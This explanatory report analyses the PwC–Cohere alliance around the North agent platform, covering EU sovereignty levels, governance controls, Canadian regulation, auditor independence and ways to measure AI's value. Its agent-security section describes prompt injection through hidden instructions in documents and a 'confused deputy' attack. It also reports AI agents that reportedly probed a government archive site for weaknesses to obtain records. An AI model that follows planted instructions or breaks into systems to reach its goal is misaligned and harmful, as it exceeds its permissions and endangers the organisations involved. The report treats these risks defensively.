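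It is a limited precedent for Cohere, because it concerned a company that ran an essential service itself. If an American company bought Cohere, clients of its hosted services would face a similar risk. A client running North on its own machines would keep its data and could continue to use the software under its licence, but it would depend on an American company for updates. Cohere's promise to keep its headquarters in Canada might not prevent such a sale, since an American parent could leave the headquarters in Toronto. A cautious client could ask for the right to end its contract, or to keep using the software for several years, if Cohere were sold.

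Germany has so far taken a different approach from the Dutch, supporting the sale of Aleph Alpha to a foreign company and asking for guarantees in return. This may be partly because Germany wants to work more closely with Canada, an ally.

### The EU's four levels

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies in the EU use. The main text sets out how providers qualify and which public bodies need which level, while an annex contains the detailed criteria. The table combines the Commission's procedure with summaries of the criteria from Mondaq and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

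| Level | Main criteria | Proof | Expected share of public-sector work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Self-assessment | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff and equipment that run the service in the EU; protection against foreign access and sanctions; a full list of software components | Independent audit | About 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship criteria for staff; exceptions for approved countries | Independent audit | About 9% |
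| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or its software; no exceptions for approved countries | Independent audit | About 1% |

Mondaq reported the Commission's working assumptions for levels 1, 2 and 4, and the 9% for level 3 is the remainder. To qualify for a level, a provider has to meet all the criteria for the levels below it too. Auditors would review their findings every year, and the Commission would publish a list of approved services.

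Every public body would need at least level 1. EU countries would also have to identify public work that helps preserve public order, in areas such as health, energy, defence and justice, and decide whether it needs level 2, 3 or 4. A public body could use an unapproved service in exceptional cases, for example if no suitable approved service existed or following the rules would be disproportionately expensive.

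The levels cover residency, operations, ownership and foreign law, but put much less weight on chips. In the summaries, the criteria on foreign components concern software. The Commission wants buyers to consider European hardware when they compare bids for innovative cloud and AI services, but it suggests that all forms of European added value together count for at most 15 of 120 points.

The proposal is not yet law. Parliament will have an equal say with the Council, which represents the member states, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Mondaq expects adoption in 2027 at the earliest and notes that the thresholds may change. The main rules would apply a year after the Act takes effect, so public bodies are unlikely to have to follow them before 2028.

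### A Canadian bank with North on its own machines

The Act would not apply to this bank, but its levels are a useful test if "Canada" replaces "the EU". The bank would meet the main requirement for level 1 because its machines and staff are in Canada. It could probably reach level 2 if Cohere supplied a full list of the software's components and let someone audit the foreign ones. At level 3, who owns the bank should matter more than who owns Cohere, because the bank runs the service.

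Level 4 would be very hard to reach. Nvidia, an American company, controls the software its GPUs need to work. Read literally, the criteria could exclude any AI service that uses Nvidia GPUs, even one run entirely by Europeans.

The bank may also be under American jurisdiction. Several large Canadian banks do business in the United States, and US courts ordered banks to produce foreign records long before the CLOUD Act. In the 1980s they fined the Bank of Nova Scotia US$1.8 million for being slow to produce records from the Caribbean. Buying from Cohere would not protect the bank from such an order, but one fewer company might receive one.

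### A Canadian ministry with North on an American cloud

This ministry could meet the main requirement for level 1 by choosing a data centre in Canada, which would keep its data in the country. Level 2 would be difficult because the cloud company would have to prevent access by the US government while remaining subject to US orders. The ministry could not reach levels 3 and 4 because an American company would own and run the cloud service. Cohere's ownership would not change these results.

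The ministry would therefore get a Canadian product but little protection from US law. It could protect itself better by keeping the encryption keys and sending less sensitive text to the model. For its most sensitive work, it would do better to use its own machines or a Canadian provider such as Bell, which offers North from its own data centres. A PwC consultant should raise this early, especially since PwC also has an alliance with Amazon's cloud business.

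### A German court

Justice is one of the areas the proposal names, so Germany would have to assess whether the court's work helps preserve public order. If it does, Germany would choose level 2, 3 or 4. Drafting public notices might need only level 2, while a terrorism case might need level 4.

The level of sovereignty would depend largely on who provides the service. If Cohere ran North for the court, it could aim for level 2 by using only staff and equipment in the EU, which the merger would make easier. For level 3, the Commission would have to approve Canada, because Cohere's current shareholders would control the merged company. Cohere could not reach level 4 while it remained under Canadian control.

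Canada's approval is not certain. The proposal requires an EU decision that the country protects personal data adequately, and the existing decision on Canada covers only commercial organisations. Canada would also have to show that it could not force Cohere to disrupt its service, and give European cloud companies equal access to its public contracts. Favouring Cohere too strongly at home could therefore make it harder for the company to sell to European courts.

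The court might instead buy the service from STACKIT, which has a German owner. This could meet the ownership test for level 3 without Canada's approval, if Cohere did not control the service in practice. It would probably still fail level 4, because Cohere's developers in Toronto would control the design and maintenance of North.

Germany might also have to assess a company in which it holds shares. The authority in the country of a provider's main establishment decides which level the provider's service has reached. If Cohere's Berlin headquarters counted as its main establishment, Germany would be both its assessor and its customer. Other EU countries would have 60 days to object, however, and the Commission could settle any dispute they referred to it.

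If the court installed North on its own machines, the levels might not apply, because they cover cloud services rather than software that a public body runs itself. The court would then have to decide for itself how much Cohere's ownership matters.

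## What governance PwC can supply, and who checks it

After choosing a supplier and a place to run North, a client must still decide what its agents may do, who approves their actions and who answers for mistakes. These decisions make up its AI governance. Individual measures, such as a limit on payments, are controls. PwC and Cohere promised to help clients "establish the governance and controls needed to deploy AI responsibly at scale", but did not list any. PwC also sells independent opinions on AI governance, so a client could pay the same firm to build its controls and to judge them.

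### The work behind "governance and controls"

In practice the promise has to cover about eight tasks. PwC and Cohere have not published how they divide the work, so the table shows a plausible division based on what each company sells.

| Task | PwC | Cohere | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | Finds and records them | Lists North's models and components | Keeps the list current |
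| Risk rating | Proposes a method | Discloses known limitations | Rates each use and accepts the risk |
| Access rights | Matches job roles to files and tools | Supplies the controls in North | Decides who may see and do what |
| Testing before release | Builds and runs tests | Fixes faults in the product | Has people outside the project review the results |
| Human approval | Suggests which steps need it | Supplies the approval step | Sets the limits and gives staff time to check |
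| Logging | Connects North's records to existing monitoring | Supplies the records | Reads and keeps them |
| Incident response | Writes the plan and runs rehearsals | Supplies fixes | Decides when to switch an agent off |
| Retirement | Plans the shutdown | Advises on what depends on the old version | Removes access and keeps the records |

*Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), is the most detailed official Canadian account of most of these tasks. OSFI is the federal regulator of banks and many insurers, and it holds each institution accountable for the models it uses. Even if the insurer in the earlier examples paid PwC to draft every document, the insurer would still be responsible for the decisions.

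An inventory is hard to keep because employees can build their own agents in North. OSFI expects an entry for each model that carries a meaningful risk, with its owner, version, data sources, approved uses, limitations and next review date. The insurer then rates each model's risk. An assistant that looks up office holiday rules would rate low, while an agent that calculates claim payments would rate high because it affects customers and money. OSFI wants the rating to reflect the risk before controls, so the insurer could not rate the claims agent low just because someone monitors it.

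A consultant should explain to the client that testing has a statistical limit. Suppose the agent handles 300 randomly chosen closed claims without a serious mistake. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 1% of claims would still have about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The insurer therefore cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 1%, or almost 500 serious mistakes a year on 50,000 claims. A clean test on 3,000 claims would reduce that figure to about 50 a year.

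North can hold an action until a person approves it, but the value of that check depends on how much time the person has. An adjuster who approves 100 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. That is long enough to read a letter, but probably too short to search a policy for an exclusion that the agent missed.

Incident plans also need to work faster than many organisations are used to. In October the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) described attacks on hundreds of organisations by a group called Storm-0940, which used AI agents for several stages of the attacks. In some cases the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it as a target. The centre advised organisations to decide in advance who can isolate an account, application or network. If only one director can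 switch off the claims agent, the insurer needs a deputy who can do it at night.

Retiring an AI agent is easy to neglect because nothing visibly breaks when a client skips it. An old agent may keep its access to the claims system long after people have stopped using the agent. When institutions retire a model, OSFI expects them to warn everyone affected, keep the model and its documents for a set period, and watch for effects on other systems.

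### Security risks particular to agents

Instructions hidden in documents are dangerous because agents cannot reliably tell the text they should work on from the instructions they should follow. Screening catches some hidden instructions. HiddenLayer sells software that monitors North's agents as they run for hidden instructions, leaks and misuse of tools, but the company has published no detection rate for North.

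Data can also leak without an attacker. An agent that is allowed to read medical files and send email could email a diagnosis to the wrong person. Each permission might be reasonable alone, so the insurer has to review them together.

Excessive permissions make every other fault worse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a purchasing agent whose owner grants it broad access to finance, email and contracts and checks the permissions only once. An attacker who gets into a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a system with high privileges that acts for someone who lacks them.

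Agents can also overstep without anyone attacking them. The research organisation Transluce found 899 requests, apparently from AI agents, to a Library and Archives Canada search service for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. According to BetaKit's *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026), 13 of them probed the site for weaknesses. The attempt failed, and Transluce could not confidently say whose agents were responsible. If its interpretation is right, an agent looking for public records tried to break in to get them. A client should therefore limit what an agent can do, as well as giving it instructions.

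### The Cyber Centre's advice on agents

In September 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Careful adoption of agentic AI*, its own edition of the six agencies' guidance, which had first appeared in May. The centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment, one of Cohere's customers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also recommends using agents "only" for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and considering whether a simpler solution would do the job.

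The agencies' practical recommendations include:

- Give each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, and check that access at every request.
- Let people decide which steps need approval, never the agent.
- Keep the logs where agents cannot change them.
- Start with little access and autonomy, and reduce both again if tests go badly.

This advice conflicts with much of what Cohere sells. In June, a month after the guidance first appeared, Cohere's vice-president of customer experience, Nic Morales, said in HiddenLayer's announcement that customers would be able to run agents that "take meaningful action across sensitive systems and data". An agent that reads disability claims or pays claims for flooded basements is hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive.

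Cohere can answer that the risk depends on what an agent can access. In its September report on the centre's advice, BetaKit noted that Michael McMillan, Cohere's head of partnerships, had said the OpenText partnership aims to give agents only the right data. The agencies also describe safeguards for high-impact actions, which suggests they expect some agents to go beyond harmless work, and they expect their caution to apply until security practices and standards mature. Their guidance can reasonably be read as advising a client to begin with low-risk tasks and give reasons for going further. It is not binding, but an insurer whose agent leaks medical files would have to explain why it ignored the advice. PwC should put its reasons in writing before it recommends an agent that handles such files.

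### The rules a Canadian client has to follow

No single Canadian law covers all of this. The requirements depend on the client's industry and on where its customers live.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OSFI Guideline E-23, on models | Federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies | Final; takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| OSFI Guideline B-10, on third parties | Federally regulated financial institutions | In effect |
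| Quebec's Law 25 | Organisations that handle personal information in Quebec | In effect |
| Federal private-sector privacy law (PIPEDA) | Banks, and businesses in provinces without an equivalent law | In effect; no replacement in force |
| Federal AI legislation | Not settled | No general AI law appears to be in force |

OSFI published the final E-23 on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management*. Institutions had almost 20 months to prepare, and about five remain. OSFI rejected requests to narrow its definition of a model. The definition covers AI methods that process input data to generate results, so an agent that recommends claim payments would almost certainly count. The law firm Torys noted in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) that the guideline applies whether an institution builds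 a model or buys it.

These rules are hard to meet with a bought model. OSFI expects institutions to know where a model's development data came from and whether it suits the purpose. An insurer cannot trace the text Command A+ was trained on, and Cohere is unlikely to hand over a full record. OSFI allows alternative controls for opaque models, so the insurer would probably rely on testing, narrow permissions and human approval. PwC could help the insurer argue that these controls are enough, but OSFI would decide whether they are.

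Under E-23, changes to a model or its supporting components should also prompt a review, so an insurer that replaces Command with Claude in North would need one. The reviewers can be the insurer's own employees or objective outsiders, but they must be independent of the model's development. The depth of their work should match the risk.

OSFI's *Third-Party Risk Management Guideline* (B-10) covers the companies themselves. PwC and Cohere would both be third parties to a bank, as would a cloud provider that ran North. OSFI expects institutions to understand the risk and importance of every such arrangement, including subcontracting, and to match their oversight to that risk and importance. The bank remains accountable for what it outsources. It would need a plan for losing Cohere and a separate one for losing PwC, since PwC's consultants may be the only people who understand the connections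 they built.

#### Automated decisions in Quebec

Quebec's private-sector privacy act, as amended by Law 25, regulates decisions that an organisation bases exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The organisation must tell the person this by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must disclose the information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision, and explain the right to correct that information. The person must also have a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Quebec's privacy regulator can impose administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts can impose higher fines.

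The word "exclusively" is hard to apply. If an adjuster studies a Quebec homeowner's file and then accepts the agent's recommendation, a person has made the decision. If she clicks "approve" on every recommendation within five seconds, the insurer could still claim human involvement, but a regulator might reasonably disagree. The insurer is safest giving the notice and explanation in both cases. To do that, it needs logs of the passages and calculations behind each recommendation, because an explanation that a language model generates weeks later may be plausible but wrong.

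Law 25 also requires an organisation to complete a privacy impact assessment before it acquires or overhauls an information system that involves personal information, and another before it sends personal information outside Quebec. Installing North in a Toronto data centre could require both assessments, even though the data never leaves Canada.

#### Federal AI and privacy law

Canada's first attempt at a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. By June 2026 there was a newer federal AI bill, which safety advocates wanted more work on, according to a story linked from Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*. Private companies therefore still rely mainly on privacy law and the rules of their own industries. Federal departments have more specific duties under a Treasury Board directive, which requires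 them to assess the impact of automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also calls for stronger oversight and auditability when a system can act.

Parliament has moved faster on police access to data. The House of Commons passed Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, on 18 June 2026. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026) reported that the privacy law meant to balance it was "parked until 2030". The Senate proposed amendments to C-22 in late November. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reported that the House version would make electronic service providers keep more metadata, such as records of who contacted whom, and make it easier for police and intelligence officers to obtain. It is unclear whether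 a company hosting North would count as such a provider. A client that bought a Canadian product to keep its data from foreign governments should check what data its own government could demand.

### What PwC Canada's AI assurance covers

PwC Canada sells two services from which a client's board, customers or regulator could learn whether the client's AI governance is sound. It launched Assurance for AI in June 2025 and a certification service for ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, in February 2026.

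A management system is a set of policies, responsibilities and routines, not software. To get an ISO 42001 certificate, an organisation must show that it identifies AI risks, assigns people to deal with them, checks the results and corrects problems. The certifier first examines the documents and then tests whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits each year.

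An insurer could hold a valid certificate and still pay claims from an outdated policy. The certifier would have examined whether the insurer has a process for finding and correcting such mistakes, but not checked each answer. PwC Canada (2026) describes the certificate more generously, as assurance that an organisation's AI systems "are designed and managed responsibly". That description is fair as far as management goes, but readers could easily take it as a judgement of the systems themselves.

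As part of assurance for AI, PwC Canada offers to examine a particular system's fairness, robustness, data, security and monitoring. For formal assurance, the accountant compares the system with stated criteria and provides one of two levels of assurance. "Reasonable assurance" takes more work and leads to a positive opinion, for example that access controls operated effectively from January to June. "Limited assurance" leads to a weaker statement that the accountant found nothing to suggest the controls were ineffective.

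An opinion covers only the criteria used in the assessment, so a clean report on access controls would not cover whether the claims agent interprets policies correctly. PwC Canada also sells "AI Trust" services that help clients improve their systems, but these may not result in an opinion. A client that wants to show a report to its regulator should therefore ask whether the service includes an opinion and, if so, which criteria and period it covers.

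### Rules against checking one's own work

Accountants' independence rules exist because a reviewer who built a system has reasons to find it satisfactory. In the earlier invented example, PwC earns C$2.5 million during the insurer's pilot and expects another C$1.4 million if North goes into production. If PwC also charged C$150,000 for an assurance report, a bad result would put that C$1.4 million at risk, more than nine times the fee for the report. Accountants call this a self-interest threat. PwC's staff would also have to report their colleagues' mistakes, which accountants call a self-review threat.

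Canadian accountants must be independent when they audit accounts or give other formal assurance. The rules are strictest for audits of public companies. An auditor may not make management decisions for such a client, and generally may not design or install systems that produce significant figures in the client's accounts. An auditor also may not have a close business relationship with a company it audits, unless the relationship is insignificant and the money involved is immaterial. The international ethics code for accountants lists marketing a client's products as an example of a close relationship.

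ISO certifiers follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars a certifier and the rest of its legal entity from offering consultancy on management systems. If a related company has advised the client, the usual safeguard is a gap of at least two years before certification. Writing a client's AI policies and procedures is close to the standard's definition of consultancy, and PwC has promised Cohere's clients help with that kind of work.

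PwC Canada's announcement leaves some doubt about how the firm applies these limits. The firm promises to help businesses "assess and strengthen" their AI governance, though a certifier may only assess. It also uses "accreditation" for a service it elsewhere calls certification. Accreditation is a higher body's approval of a certifier, and PwC Canada did not name any body that had accredited it. The firm may well keep certification in a separate company with its own staff. A client should ask for the certifier's legal name and proof of its accreditation for ISO 42001.

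The table applies these rules to the alliance.

| PwC's existing role | Additional job | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor of Cohere | Selling and installing North with Cohere | Not allowed, unless the relationship is insignificant |
| Auditor of a listed insurer | Installing a claims agent that feeds the accounts | Not allowed |
| Auditor of a listed insurer | Installing a search tool for office policies | Probably allowed if the audit committee approves |
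| Installer of North and author of the client's AI policies | Certifying the client under ISO 42001 | Not allowed for the same entity; a related one should wait two years |
| Installer of North | Formal assurance on the same agent | Very hard to justify because PwC would review its own work |
| Adviser on which model to buy | Installing North | No audit rule prevents it, but PwC should disclose its interests |

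The last combination will probably be the most common. PwC could favour its alliance partners, and it could also favour whichever product needs the most installation work. Independence rules for auditors don't protect a client that only buys advice, so the client has to ask whether each option would bring PwC a margin, a referral fee or a later contract.

Auditor independence rules could affect some of Cohere's most natural customers. RBC was North's first customer, and its annual reports name PwC as its auditor since 2016. Because RBC sells shares in the United States, PwC has to meet the independence rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as well as Canada's. RBC can use North, but PwC would have to refuse much of the work of connecting North to systems that feed the bank's financial statements. HCLTech would not have this problem because it does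 not audit banks.

### Ernst & Young and PeopleSoft

The closest precedent for an alliance between an accounting firm and a software supplier dates from the 1990s. Ernst & Young audited PeopleSoft, an American maker of business software, while also doing business with it. Ernst & Young's tax practice used PeopleSoft's code in a product for managing employees posted abroad, and agreed to pay PeopleSoft at least US$300,000 in royalties. Its consultants earned hundreds of millions of dollars installing PeopleSoft's software for other companies, and the two firms promoted their relationship to customers.

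The SEC argued that an auditor with so much to gain from PeopleSoft's success could not be independent of the company. Ernst & Young replied that its conduct was proper under the profession's rules. The case concerned only the relationship between the two firms, as the SEC did not claim that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong.

In April 2004 an SEC administrative law judge, Brenda Murray, ruled against Ernst & Young. She ordered it to give up about US$1.7 million in audit fees, plus interest, and to hire an independent consultant to review its practices. She also barred it from accepting new SEC-registered audit clients for six months. The ban was the most serious part of the penalty, since the fees were tiny compared with the consulting revenue.

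PwC's agreement with Cohere resembles the consulting side of that relationship. It is legal as long as no PwC firm audits Cohere. The precedent would not apply directly to a private Canadian company, but Canada's rule on close business relationships would probably lead to the same result.

Cohere is privately owned and does not appear to have named its auditor publicly. There is no sign that the auditor is PwC, and PwC's procedures should have caught such a conflict before the alliance was announced. If Cohere ever sells shares to the public, it will have to publish audited accounts and name the auditor, who must have been independent for the years those accounts cover. PwC therefore probably cannot do that work while the alliance lasts.

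### PwC's 2019 settlement

PwC's American firm has settled a case over installing software for a company it audited. According to the SEC's September 2019 order, PwC staff helped design and install governance, risk and compliance software, which companies use to control access to financial systems, among other tasks. The software related to the client's financial reporting, and PwC staff made decisions that belonged to the client's managers. As the auditor, PwC would then have had to test or rely on controls it had helped create.

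The SEC also found that PwC had failed to give the audit committees of 15 audit clients the required information about its non-audit services. These committees of directors oversee the auditor and must approve its non-audit work. PwC had described some consulting projects as audit work, which made the problem harder to notice. The SEC blamed breakdowns in the firm's quality controls. PwC agreed to pay more than US$7.9 million, including a US$3.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The partner responsible paid US$25,000 and accepted a suspension from auditing SEC-registered companies.

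A North project for an audit client could easily repeat this pattern. An approval limit for claim payments is a financial control, and a consultant who sets that limit at C$15,000 has made a management decision. If the consultant presents options and a manager at the insurer chooses, PwC avoids that mistake, but it may still have built a system that it has to audit. A contract labelled "AI governance" could cover a harmless staff training course or the same kind of work that led to the settlement.

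The case involved PwC's American firm rather than PwC Canada, and the work took place years ago. It is relevant mainly because PwC had independence procedures then too, and they failed.

### PwC's safeguards and the case for using one firm

PwC's firms use shared databases to check whether a potential client or business partner is an audit client anywhere in the network. The partner in charge of an audit must authorise other services for that client, and PwC reviews joint business relationships before it enters them. It also trains staff on independence and has them confirm each year that they followed the rules. These procedures should reliably catch a simple conflict, such as an alliance with an audit client, but they are less reliable when whether a conflict exists depends on what a consultant does halfway through a project.

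Outsiders check some of PwC's work. The Canadian Public Accountability Board inspects its audits of public companies, and accreditors oversee the certifiers they accredit. Nobody routinely inspects ordinary consulting projects, so a client that hires PwC to design AI controls has to rely on its contract and its own staff.

A client has good reasons to let one firm do several of these jobs. The people who connected North to the claims system know where its permissions are weak, and an outside reviewer could spend weeks learning the same thing. If an agent makes a bad payment, fewer companies can blame each other when the client has used one integrator. PwC Canada can also bring engineers, auditors and regulatory specialists to the same project. Many clients need that help, as only 45% of Canadian chief executives in a PwC survey said their organisations had formal processes for responsible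 AI and AI risks.

These advantages justify having PwC design the controls, write the tests and correct faults, but not relying on its opinion of the finished system. In the insurer's case, a separate review at C$150,000 would add about 2% to the C$7.05 million it spends over three years. The review may not require another firm, since OSFI accepts internal reviewers who took no part in development. The insurer's risk team could choose the closed claims for the final test, keep them from PwC until the agent is ready, and report the results directly to the people who decide whether the agent goes into production.

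## Whether such projects produce measurable value

An independent reviewer can tell the insurer whether its claims agent pays the right amounts, but not whether the agent is worth its cost. PwC and Cohere promised to help clients turn AI investment into "measurable business value" but did not define a measure. A reasonable definition is a measured change in something the client cares about, such as costs, revenue or waiting times, that would not have happened without the project. The hard part is usually showing that the project caused the change.

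### Use, time, cost and profit

Suppliers and clients report at least four different things as value.

| Measure | What the insurer might report | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 1,600 of 2,000 employees open North every week | Whether it helps them |
| Time saved | An adjuster settles a claim in four hours instead of five | What she does with the extra hour |
| Cost saved | The insurer spends less on wages, overtime or outside adjusters | What North and PwC cost |
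| Profit | Savings and new revenue exceed the full cost of the project | Benefits to customers and staff |

Because a ministry makes no profit, it would have to judge a project's value by what the ministry's service costs, how long people wait and how many decisions the ministry gets wrong.

### How a team can save a fifth of its time and no money

All the figures in this example are invented. The insurer has a team of 50 adjusters who work 40 hours a week and cost C$100,000 each per year. A claim takes five hours, so the team settles 400 a week. With North, a claim takes four hours, so the same 400 claims take 1,600 hours a week instead of 2,000. This saves 20% of the team's time, which a consultant could value at C$1 million a year.

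But North does not increase the number of burst-pipe claims, which stays at 400 a week. If the insurer keeps all 50 adjusters on the same pay, its wage bill stays at C$5 million. It also pays C$35,000 a year for licences, at the earlier price of C$700 each, and perhaps C$200,000 for the team's share of PwC's fees, which leaves it C$235,000 a year worse off.

The insurer could save money by leaving posts empty when adjusters resign. Three empty posts would cover the project's cost, and ten would save C$765,000 a year after costs. The insurer could also sell more policies without hiring more adjusters, but only if customers want to buy them.

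The adjusters could instead spend the extra hours checking claims more carefully. If the team pays out C$160 million a year, cutting overpayments by 0.5% of that amount would save C$800,000. Overpayments could also rise. An hour of an adjuster's time costs about C$50, so one wrong payment of C$10,000 cancels the savings from about 200 claims. An insurer that measures only speed would miss both effects.

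### A baseline and a comparison group

The insurer first needs a baseline, a record of how the team performed before it started using North. A year of figures on hours per claim, overtime, payments to outside firms and payment errors would be enough for most purposes. A baseline alone can mislead because other things change at the same time. For example, a mild winter brings fewer difficult claims.

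A comparison group deals with this problem. The insurer could choose half its adjusters at random, give them North for six months and send both halves the same mix of claims. Suppose the time per claim falls from 5 hours to 4 in the group with North, and from 5 hours to 4.6 in the other group because the insurer introduced a simpler claim form during the trial. North's effect is then 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 hours, or 12% rather than 20%. Random selection matters because volunteers tend to be keener than their colleagues, and are often faster.

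The insurer should measure savings from its payroll and invoices rather than from employees' estimates of the time they saved. Savings are easiest to measure during a pilot, because once everyone has the software, there is no comparison group. In the earlier example, the insurer could compare the 500 employees who used North in the first year with the 1,500 who did not.

### What executives report

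Most of the available evidence comes from surveys. PwC's latest annual CEO survey, published in January 2026, covered 4,454 people in 95 countries. According to Search Engine Journal's *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI*, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI over the previous year. Thirty percent reported higher revenue and 26% reported lower costs, including 12% who reported both, while 22% reported higher costs.

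PwC counted only changes of 2% or more, which is a large change for a single project to produce. If that means 2% of the whole company's costs, an insurer with costs of C$1 billion would have to save C$20 million. Leaving the ten posts empty in the example saves C$1 million, more than four times what the project costs, but the chief executive could still truthfully report no benefit.

McKinsey's survey had no such threshold and still found that most organisations had not gained. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported that 37% of the 1,719 people surveyed across 97 countries in May and June 2026 attributed at least some of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, roughly operating profit) to AI. The figure was 39% the year before, and most of the 37% put the effect below 5% of EBIT, according to Clubic's *L'investissement IA grimpe,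 l'impact sur les profits fait du surplace, selon McKinsey*. Meanwhile, the share of AI-using organisations that were expanding its use across the business rose from 38% to 44%.

In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 14% said it had reduced their organisation's workforce. This would make sense if many companies were in the same position as the insurer with 50 adjusters. Gains were easier to find in individual business functions. In supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, about four in ten respondents whose organisations used AI for that work reported cost reductions, mostly of 10% or less.

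Canadian companies seem to be behind those elsewhere. A June 2026 report by the accounting and advisory firm BDO Canada found that 46% of the business leaders it surveyed were experimenting with AI without a meaningful return, and that only 18% were building it into their operations. BDO suggested that some leaders may not notice AI that arrives inside other software, according to The Canadian Press' *AI not yielding meaningful return for nearly half of business leaders* (2026). PwC Canada's *Canadian CEOs record sharp departure from global sentiment as optimism dips* (2026) reported that 94% of the 133 Canadian chief executives in PwC's survey used AI to some extent but only 29% used it at scale, compared with 43% worldwide. With a sample this small, the 29% could be off by about eight points through chance alone, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

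### What these surveys can and cannot show

Repeating a survey's questions over time is a good way to track whether use is spreading and whether executives are satisfied. McKinsey found the same pattern when it separately analyzed 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, so the flat profit figure probably does not result from differences in who replied each year.

Surveys are much weaker evidence of what caused a result. Few respondents have a comparison group, and many cannot see their company's accounts in detail. McKinsey's respondents included nearly 200 employees below management level. Respondents' forecasts are even less reliable. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, more than twice the share who later said it had.

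PwC found that companies with strong "AI foundations", such as rules for responsible use and systems that connect easily, were three times as likely to report meaningful returns, according to ITPro's *CEOs are fed up with poor returns on investment from AI*. In a separate analysis, PwC found that companies using AI in their products and customer services had profit margins almost four percentage points higher. But well-run, profitable companies can afford better systems and more AI, so they might have had higher margins without AI.

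McKinsey's equivalent is a group of 92 "high performers", who credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. In April 2026 Accenture similarly found that changes to processes lag behind the use of AI, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. It is plausible that value depends on redesign, and this fits the example, in which the insurer saves money only if it reorganises the team. However, consultancies sell redesign, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The high performers were also twice as likely to have a defined way of measuring AI's effect, so some of the other companies may have gained without knowing it.

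### Studies with a comparison group

Researchers have measured the effects of AI more directly in a few settings. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. This is good evidence that AI can save time in work fairly similar to an adjuster's, but it does not show whether the employer made more money.

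In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. The records showed no significant change in pay or hours in any occupation, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Employers might still have gained from better or faster work, which payroll data would not show.

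People can also be wrong about whether they have saved time at all. In an early 2025 experiment with 16 experienced software developers, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown doesn't show how today's tools perform, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reported savings.

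All three studies used tools much weaker than those of late 2026, and none examined an agentic platform that a consultancy had installed.

### Whether an outside partner helps

PwC's offer assumes that clients do better with outside help. The best-known figures supporting this assumption come from NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops standards for networks of AI agents. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported that customised tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools that companies built themselves. Employees also used the outside tools almost twice as much. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

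It is not clear how the researchers arrived at the 67%. Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, but they wrote that they lacked precise data on how many projects companies had started. One of their tables lists almost the same numbers, 66% and 33%, as shares of all deployments, which is a different quantity from a success rate.

Suppose 30 projects reached deployment, 20 with partners and 10 in-house. Partnered projects would then account for 67% of deployments.

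| Projects started | Success rate with partners | Success rate in-house |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with partners, 60 in-house | 67% | 17% |
| 60 with partners, 15 in-house | 33% | 67% |

Challapally and colleagues saw many more in-house projects than partnered ones, so the second row probably doesn't describe their sample. But the true gap could be larger or smaller than the one they reported.

The figures also fit poorly with the rest of the report, which says that 20% of organisations piloted specialised AI tools and 5% succeeded with them. That is a success rate of 25% among those that ran a pilot. If partnered pilots succeeded 67% of the time and in-house ones 33%, the overall rate should be between 33% and 67%. "Deployment" may therefore have been easier to reach than "success", in which case the 67% is weak evidence of value.

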